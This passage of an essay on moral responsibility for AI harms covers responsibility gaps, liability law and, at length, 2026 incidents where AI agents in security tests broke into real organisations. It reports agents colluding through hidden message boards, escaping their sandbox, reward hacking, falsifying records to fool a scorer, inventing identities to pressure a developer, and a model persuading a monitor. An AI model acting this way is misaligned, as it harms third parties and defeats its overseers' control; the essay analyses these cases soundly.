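People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control to prevent it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. Both conditions go back to Aristotle. "Should have known" covers negligence, so a driver who never checks the brakes can't plead ignorance when they fail. The engineer in version A of the power grid example typed the wrong limit and knew what a wrong limit could do, and so meets both conditions.

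A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no person meets the conditions for responsibility. The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. Their programmers choose only the examples and the training method, and if a machine keeps learning in use, its surroundings shape it too. Matthias concluded that the makers and operators of such a machine cannot predict its behaviour even in principle, so they cannot fairly be held morally responsible or liable for it. He thought society would have to either accept the gap or give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic.

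But a company can often predict that something will go wrong without knowing when or where. Suppose it runs 10,000 copies of a system, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of doing serious unauthorised damage. Nobody can say which copies will do it, but the company should expect around ten incidents a year, and the chance of having none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The company could hardly claim that the first incident was unforeseeable.

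Matthias's argument is stronger when a system causes a kind of harm that nobody has seen before. Such gaps in responsibility may close quickly, because once one company has published a report of an incident, its competitors have been warned.

### Sparrow's argument about killer robots

Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and it has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow considers who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

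The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. The more the aircraft learns from experience, the less its choices reflect the programmers' work. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, just as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison is good enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for decisions he or she did not control.

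The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that blaming it makes sense only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer that people would take as seriously as human suffering. He doubts that any machine will have this capacity. If one did, sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using robots, because its death would matter as much as a soldier's.

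Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes real decisions that a commander does not fully control but is too young to answer for them. He believes a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would help only for a time, because of the same competitive pressure that Branwen describes.

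For Sparrow, an autonomous system does more than choose the means to an assigned objective. The aircraft in his example acts for ends that it has in some sense chosen, and he accepts that the weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery. The system in version C, which hides fault reports to meet its managers' target, falls somewhere between that aircraft and artillery, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to it.

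He also assumes that if an agent's actions are truly its own, nobody else can be responsible for them. This seems too strong. If a warehouse owner knowingly hires an arsonist as a night watchman and the warehouse burns down, the arsonist chose to light the fire, but the owner is also to blame.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* makes the opposite complaint, that it is incoherent to imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. Sparrow's child soldiers seem to be a good counterexample, since they make genuine decisions without bearing responsibility for them.

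### Whether the gap can be filled

Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, or think people can fill it. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders have more control than Sparrow allows. They control whether an autonomous weapon does harm by deciding whether and where to use it, and they can be responsible for what happens under their command. This argument deals well with the control condition but helps less with foresight, because an officer can control whether a weapon is launched and still have no reason to expect a massacre.

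Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017) pointed out that a responsibility gap exists only if nobody is to blame and it still seems fitting to hold somebody to account. When lightning strikes a house, nobody is to blame, but there is no gap because holding somebody to account wouldn't seem fitting. They thought most of the supposed gaps could be resolved with everyday ideas about responsibility. On this approach, a harm from a learning machine is either the result of somebody's negligence or an accident. Victims may find it hard to accept that the harm was an accident when a company has made money from the machine, but they may then want compensation more than blame.

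Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and propose that a person of high standing could volunteer in advance to take responsibility. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A general who accepted it would have agreed to answer for whatever the robots did, which removes some of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow. Still, agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty of what the robots did.

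Daniel Tigard's "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) relies on the fact that there are several kinds of responsibility, and one may still apply when another does not. This matters a great deal in Version C.

| Meaning of "responsible" | In version C |
|---|---|
| Deserves blame | The managers or the supplier, if a careful person would have expected the system to hide reports; otherwise perhaps nobody |
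| Owes the public an explanation | The grid company |
| Owes compensation | The company, the supplier or their insurers, depending on the law |
| Has to prevent a repeat | The company, the supplier and the regulator |

Only the first row of the table could be empty, so Matthias and Sparrow may be right that a learning system can leave nobody to blame. There would still be people responsible for explaining the harm, paying for it and preventing it from happening again.

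### The problem of many hands

Blame could be hard to assign long before machines could learn. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, and the manufacturer had removed mechanical safeguards used in earlier models and was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. Many people had contributed to the harm, most of them only in a small way.

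The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* treats the complexity of computer systems and Matthias's gap together, and in practice they are easy to confuse. One way to separate them is to ask whether everyone involved could have foreseen the harm if they had pooled what they knew before the accident. If so, the problem was many hands, and if not, the system's learning may have left a real gap.

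Version C probably fails this test for a gap, because the people involved together knew enough to see the danger. The managers knew they were rewarding fewer reported outages, the engineers knew the system could edit the fault log, and AI researchers have known for years that systems exploit badly chosen targets. The problem of many hands also has a more familiar remedy, which is to give one person in the company the job of collecting the warnings and the authority to act on them.

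### The moral crumple zone and the Uber crash

When responsibility is spread across many people, the person nearest the failure tends to get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, but this protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island, where much of the early criticism fell on the operators.

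The Uber crash of March 2018, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe used as an example, is a good test of the idea because investigators had a record of almost everything the car and its operator did. The victim, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several more times as one or the other, and finally as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

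The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was coming. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such emergencies, in case the alarm was false, and not to warn the operator during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash altogether. It no longer could, so the software began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

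If the car had braked hard when the one-second delay began, it might still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed. Judging by the recorded speeds, it was then about 22 metres from her, travelling at 43 mph. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres, but brakes take a moment to reach full force.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up with one second left. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had cut the number of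 operators in each car from two to one, which left nobody to notice if the remaining one stopped watching. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving.

The NTSB doesn't assign blame, so that was left to prosecutors. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. No Uber manager or engineer was prosecuted. FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash* reports that the company settled with Herzberg's family soon after she died.

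This fits Elish's description in part. Only Vasquez was criminally punished for the crash, which the NTSB's chairman called the "last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) also quotes him as saying that Uber had not made safety its top priority. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Bainbridge had warned of this fading attention in 1983, so Uber should have expected it.

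But Elish's term is for people who had little control, and Vasquez had more. Watching the road was her main job, and she could have put the phone away. It seems fairest to assign some of the blame to her and some to others. Uber's engineers had written the rules that discarded Herzberg's track and delayed the brakes, and they could have worked out what those rules would do, so the crash didn't involve a responsibility gap of Matthias's kind.

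### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to ask specialists who should answer for AI's harms. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and recruited 272 people from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk.

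The experts considered 24 kinds of risk but mostly rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. They rated each risk twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

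| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (misuse) | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, five remained above 10%, and none fell below 5%. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

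These averages provide little support for either side. The 95% interval for misuse runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the misalignment figure, and different groups of people rated the two risks. The "dangerous capabilities" category covers harm from misuse, misalignment and plain failure, so nobody can assign its 21.5% to any one of them. Adding the rows together could also count the same disaster more than once.

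The numbers are opinions and are probably high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments put the risk by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though the questions were about far worse events, such as 800 million deaths. The financial threshold is also fairly low for a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage without putting the United States in danger of collapse.

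The experts then rated seven groups, such as AI developers and members of the public, on how vulnerable each was to every risk and how responsible it was for dealing with that risk. They rated users and other people affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. In the main results, neither group had more than moderate responsibility, although the discussion section describes users as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The experts held developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for nearly every risk, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable.

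Saeri and colleagues compare this to aviation, where passengers die in a crash but manufacturers and regulators are expected to prevent it. They worry that AI lacks the mandatory standards and liability rules that give airlines and aircraft makers a reason to be careful. They also fear the problem of many hands, where each group that shares responsibility may leave it to the others.

A minority of the experts preferred to view AI as a tool. One, writing about discrimination by AI, argued that holding knife makers responsible for stabbings would only lead them to make blunt knives, while criminals switched to clubs. Another compared AI to social media, where people are responsible for the falsehoods they share but the platforms are the best place to intervene. The second expert was discussing how to prevent harm, while the first was discussing who is guilty of it.

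The study's definition of responsibility combines who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. A fire brigade would score high on the first two even though it doesn't start fires. The high ratings for regulators therefore don't mean that the experts think regulators cause AI disasters, and the ratings for developers don't measure how much of the harm would be their fault. The panel's makeup may also have affected the ratings. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, nine worked at frontier AI companies and twelve in government, so the panel was mostly assigning responsibility to other people.

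### What the law does with "the AI did it"

Judges can decide who pays for a harm without settling whether machines make decisions. In October 2025, the governor of California approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill bars defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the state's federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the technology lobby group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

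The law firm Baker Botts connects California's act to a 1979 IBM saying that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. Companies have let computers make such decisions anyway, and under the act they cannot shift responsibility to the computer.

AB 316 removes one excuse but keeps other defenses. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly at fault. A careful company whose system did something unforeseeable could therefore still win a negligence case, so the act leaves Matthias's gap largely unchanged.

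The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further because an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. The directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. If the technology is so complex that a defect or causal link would be excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

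The directive also requires courts judging whether a product was defective to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its sale. Its preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Matthias thought that unpredictability would make it unfair to hold manufacturers liable, whereas European lawmakers have come close to treating it as a reason for liability.

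Some gaps remain. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. After the blackout in version C, a patient whose breathing machine stopped might have a claim against the supplier of the AI system, but a shop that lost a week's sales would have to rely on other law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on negligence involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

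Liability is also weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has, and a catastrophe could destroy the courts that would order it to pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. If removing the risk cost $1 billion, society would be $4 billion better off on average, but the company would spend more than it expected to lose.

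### Why a responsible human doesn't rule out a distinct cause

Employers have long had to pay for harm that their staff do at work. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the company is usually liable, even if it trained the driver well. The driver still played a part, but the law holds the company liable because it can pay, profits from the deliveries and decides whom to hire.

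The same is true when a system chooses its own means. In version C, the managers can be to blame for setting a poor target and leaving the fault log open to editing. But if they had set the same target for a program that only counted reports, the reports would have reached the log and the crews would have gone out. It took the system's choice of method, as well as the managers' mistakes, to keep the crews from going out.

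When amplification theorists find a human responsible for a harm, the system may still have added to the danger. The people who installed it may also be responsible even if it acted against its instructions. California's AB 316 illustrates this. It bans the defence that an AI acted autonomously, which would have been unnecessary unless defendants might plausibly have used it. How much the people and the system each contributed to a particular harm depends on what would have happened if either had behaved differently.

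## Dividing the causes of the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking part in security tests broke into the computers of real organisations. Commentators disagreed about whether the people running the tests or the agents were mainly at fault. There was evidence for both views, because people had left a route to the outside world open or poorly guarded, and agents had used it in ways nobody intended. But a harm often can't be divided neatly between its causes, and asking which was the main cause assumes that it can.

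### What "mainly" can mean

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model for diseases with several causes. In this model, a sufficient cause is a full set of conditions that together produce a disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. If any component is missing, that set no longer produces the disease, though a different set still might.

The inherited disorder phenylketonuria is a standard example. A child who has it cannot properly break down phenylalanine, which is present in most protein, and the build-up damages the brain. The damage requires both the faulty gene and an ordinary diet, so doctors can prevent most of it with a special diet. It is therefore correct to call the damage both 100% genetic and 100% dietary.

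AI incidents can work the same way. In the following invented example, the number of harmful incidents per 100 runs of a test depends on the set-up and the agent.

| | Set-up correct | Set-up faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps to its instructions | 0 | 2 |
| Agent overreaches | 1 | 10 |

A company with both problems has 10 incidents per 100 runs. Correcting the set-up would leave 1 incident, preventing 90% of the harm. Stopping the overreach would leave 2, preventing 80%. These percentages are the attributable shares of the two causes, and they add up to 170%.

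The total exceeds 100% because 7 of the 10 incidents require both causes. Removing either cause would prevent those 7, so both shares include them. Of the other 3 incidents, 2 would happen with the faulty set-up alone and 1 with the overreach alone. Counting the 7 only once gives 90 + 80 − 70 = 100%.

The credit also depends on the order of the repairs. If the company corrects the set-up first, the rate falls by 9, and retraining the agent afterwards removes only 1 more. If it retrains the agent first, the rate falls by 8, and correcting the set-up removes the other 2. Averaging the two orders assigns 5.5 incidents to the set-up and 4.5 to the agent. These figures add up to 10 because the average splits the 7 joint incidents equally, but the table provides no evidence that an equal split is correct.

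Someone who says that the set-up was mainly to blame may mean that correcting it would prevent more harm, that correcting it would be easier, or that somebody behaved badly. People also tend to blame whatever was unusual. After a house fire, investigators blame the match and ignore the oxygen in the room, but in a laboratory chamber that should contain no oxygen, they would blame the leak that let it in. Similarly, a security engineer who expects agents to try everything will blame the open network, while an alignment researcher who expects every network to have holes will blame the agent.

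### Two tests for a real incident

Nobody has a table of rates for the incidents of 2026, but two questions help show whether human error and the system's autonomy were each necessary for the harm. Would the harm have happened if people had set up the test correctly? Would an ordinary program, which only follows steps that somebody wrote, have caused it in the same faulty set-up? If the answer to both is no, both causes were necessary.

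A "no" to the second question shows that the agent's choice of means mattered, but not that the agent disobeyed anyone, because an ordinary program lacks the skill to break into most companies. It would be fairer to compare the agent with an equally capable one that stays within its instructions, and some of the incidents come close to allowing that comparison.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of its production systems, which serve its users. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

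Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that each agent was instructed to use only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service. About 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

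Some of the human errors were in the test itself. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, many of them probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to attack in the intended way, which would be at least 269 tasks. If they are right, models must have passed at least about 70 of those tasks in an unintended way.

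OpenAI also missed warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and late that month an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden use of the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. The responders rebuilt the service and removed the weakness, but the leaders of incident response did not realise how significant the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day.

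Press accounts of this record differ in their conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. But CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

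A correct set-up would almost certainly have prevented the breach. Agents on a sealed network could not have reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But a correct set-up would have been hard to achieve, because the agents got out through flaws in another company's software that nobody had found before. It seems harsh to call OpenAI careless for not fixing them. There is better evidence of human error after 5 July, when OpenAI knew its agents could find such flaws and still let them use the same service.

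An ordinary program given the same impossible task in the same set-up would have stopped or repeated the failed step rather than attacked anyone. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, but at least one agent refused because it judged the operation malicious. The set-up therefore didn't force agents to attack, but so few held back that the cause was probably how OpenAI had trained the models.

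### How the agents learned to overreach

OpenAI's review of the training supports this. Some training tasks were broken, and agents that got round the problem improperly still earned a reward. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to read the original, copied it and received full credit. Another had to give a social media post a particular time. The website offered no way to set one, so the agent took control of the computer and changed the time. The review found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model.

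So human error partly caused the overreach too. An amplification theorist could classify it as "faulty set-up" and conclude that people caused everything, but the two errors need different repairs. Sealing the network would have contained these agents without changing what they had learned, and they might have behaved the same way wherever somebody used them next.

After the breach, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that accompany OpenAI's commercial coding agent could cut the rate to less than 1% of its earlier level. This would be an attributable share of over 99%, but it is unclear whether that share belongs to the set-up or to the agent. The instructions are part of the set-up, since people wrote them, but they work by getting the agent to stay within bounds. A rule alone is evidently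 not enough, because ExploitGym's instructions also set a limit and the agents spent enormous effort trying to get round it.

### What the agents knew and wanted

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". This contradicts early accounts such as Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the agents had not known they were hacking and were just completing a task.

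OpenAI says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, but according to Wijk and colleagues, they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. They did not submit them because they believed that the scorer would check their records and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI had not included any such check, so submitting the answers would have worked. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company partly because they overestimated the test's protections.

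On either account, the agents were pursuing the goal they were given, as in version C of the power grid example. They also tried to hide what they were doing. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records the investigators examined, all of them small trials. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents meant to deceive the scorer, not people, but the same technique could presumably mislead a human reader.

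The investigation was only partly independent. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at certain dates. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. Since the records were too long for three people to read, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that Sol misled them, but they stand by their conclusions.

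### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each test, Claude had to retrieve secret information from another machine by any method. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. This was false because Anthropic and Irregular, the company supplying the environment, had misunderstood each other. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look.

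Claude had therefore been told something untrue, whereas OpenAI's agents had bypassed a restriction they knew about. But the three models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
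| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code in a public software library, where 15 real systems ran it | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

None of this would have happened if Irregular's environment had been closed to the internet, as both companies believed it was. The results of the second test vary more between cases. In the Opus 4.7 case, an ordinary attack program aimed at the fictional company's name might have reached the real company too, so the coincidence of names could have caused some harm without any AI. It is much harder to imagine an ordinary program doing what Mythos 5 did. To publish its code, the model needed an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so it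 tried to raise money to buy one. When that failed, it found another email provider.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software around a model. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which comes from an automated incident monitor and does not represent the organisation's official views, similarly labels the case a malfunction due to misconfiguration. This judgment seems fair for the early part of each run, when Claude had good reason to think everything it found was part of the exercise. It fits the later part of the Opus 4.7 runs badly, because by then the model had noticed that its target was real.

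A later assessment by Anthropic adds a fourth incident and contradicts the company's July explanation of the first three, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. By noze's account, Anthropic found that the reasoning behind the attacks was biased and that the model's reasoning had persuaded a monitor.

Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the code would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. If the model tends to believe whatever lets it continue, its false belief came partly from that tendency and only partly from the people who misinformed it. The internal model received the same misleading instructions but eventually worked out the truth. This suggests a better agent would have reduced the harm. However, each model faced a different scenario,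 and Anthropic warns against treating the three cases as a controlled comparison.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July exercise that came closer to a controlled comparison by accident. Seven models attempted a security challenge across 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Two of the actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Mythos 5. These counts give the following rates.

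| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them, who refused the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, then replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have corrected a mistake. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, so the causes to be divided here are those of the attempt.

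Such different rates suggest that the choice of model mattered, but the comparison is rough because the models may have had different mixes of tasks and instructions, and the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so a single unusual run could have raised the total for Mythos 5.

AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But agents also went beyond their task in some runs where they had everything they needed, so correcting the instructions would not have prevented all of the behaviour. Blocking internet access would have prevented all of it, and AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open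 access as models became more capable.

The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what not to do on the internet. This is a weaker excuse than the false information Claude had about the simulation. A human tester would not need a written rule against deceiving strangers, and AISI had thought that models with alignment training wouldn't either. An ordinary program would not have invented people to deceive a stranger unless somebody had programmed it to.

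It is still unclear what the agent believed, and AISI calls the evidence mixed. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, the agent judged it more likely that the website was "genuinely real", yet it seems to have decided that the developers it was deceiving were part of the test. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off AI developers' products. This is an odd explanation for AISI's case, since AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and its report describes a failure of its own monitoring.

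### Why the shares remain unknown

The incidents are good evidence that the two causes acted together, but poor evidence of how much each contributed. To fill in the table of rates, researchers would have to run the same agents in a corrected set-up, run more restrained agents in the faulty one, and count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, but researchers can learn little from this rate about the danger of the faulty set-up unless they know how many runs were actually open to the internet and gave Claude a reason to use it.

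The incidents are not a random sample either. All three organisations had switched off safeguards that customers' versions of the models would have, so the rates could be much lower in ordinary use. The rates could also be higher than the published cases suggest, because Anthropic found its breaches only when it searched for them, and the two victims it could reach had not noticed them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such cases systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by outsiders, to find out what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives.

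The shares may also change as agents improve. In the invented table, an overreaching agent does harm in only 1 of 100 runs when the set-up is correct. If agents get better at finding flaws that nobody knows about, that number will rise, because a set-up that seems correct will contain the agents less often. If it rose to 5 and the other numbers stayed the same, correcting the set-up would prevent only 50% of the harm, since the rate would fall from 10 to 5, while stopping the overreach would still prevent 80%. The Hugging Face breach gives some reason to expect this change, because OpenAI had repaired the known weakness and its agents found another within days.

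### How the AI Risk Repository codes causes

Researchers have also tried to sort the causes of AI risks in general. In 2024 Peter Slattery and colleagues published the AI Risk Repository, a database that initially held 777 risks taken from 43 earlier documents. They classified each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

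| Question | Most common answer | Second answer | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | AI system, 51% | Human, 34% | 15% |
| Is it intentional? | Unintentional, 37% | Intentional, 35% | 27% |
| When does it arise? | After deployment, 65% | Before deployment, 10% | 24% |

Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding. The shares are for the first edition of the database, which had grown to more than 1,600 risks by 2025.

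The first row gives little support to the distinct-risk view, because it counts what people have written, and an author can list a risk without any idea of how likely it is. Suppose one document lists "operators make mistakes" as one risk, and another lists nine ways in which an AI system might deceive people. AI would account for 90% of the risks in a database of the two, even if operators made mistakes every day and the deception never happened. Later authors also borrow from earlier ones, so a popular idea can appear many times without any new evidence for it. And since the documents are all about AI, their authors had more reason to describe what AI systems might do than the mistakes tired engineers might make.

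The coding also hides joint causes. Slattery and colleagues attributed each risk to AI or humans according to how the document presented it, and used "other" for risks that fitted neither category or were ambiguous. The Hugging Face breach would count towards AI if a document described it as an attack by AI agents, but towards humans if the document described it as a failure to act on warnings.

The third row shows that such counts predict little. Only 10% of the entries describe a risk that occurs before deployment, but OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

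## What each position implies for caution

Governments and companies have to choose precautions now, although nobody yet knows how much of the danger comes from people and how much from the systems they build. Each view of where a catastrophe would begin favours different precautions, and some of these interfere with one another, so a society can't simply adopt them all.

### The measures that follow from each view

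| Where the danger comes from | Measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that entrenched technology spreads | Fallbacks, a variety of suppliers, slower dependence | They cost money every year and pay off rarely |
| People who use neutral tools badly | Liability, punishment of misuse, limits on access | Some people do not fear punishment |
| Systems that choose their own means | Limits on what companies build and how freely it acts | They give up benefits, and rivals may not join in |

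Critics of entrenchment want people to be able to manage without a technology for a while. Sweden, where few people still pay in cash, advises households to keep enough of it for a week. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly for fear that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. Fallbacks like these work whether a clerk, a criminal or an AI system caused the failure.

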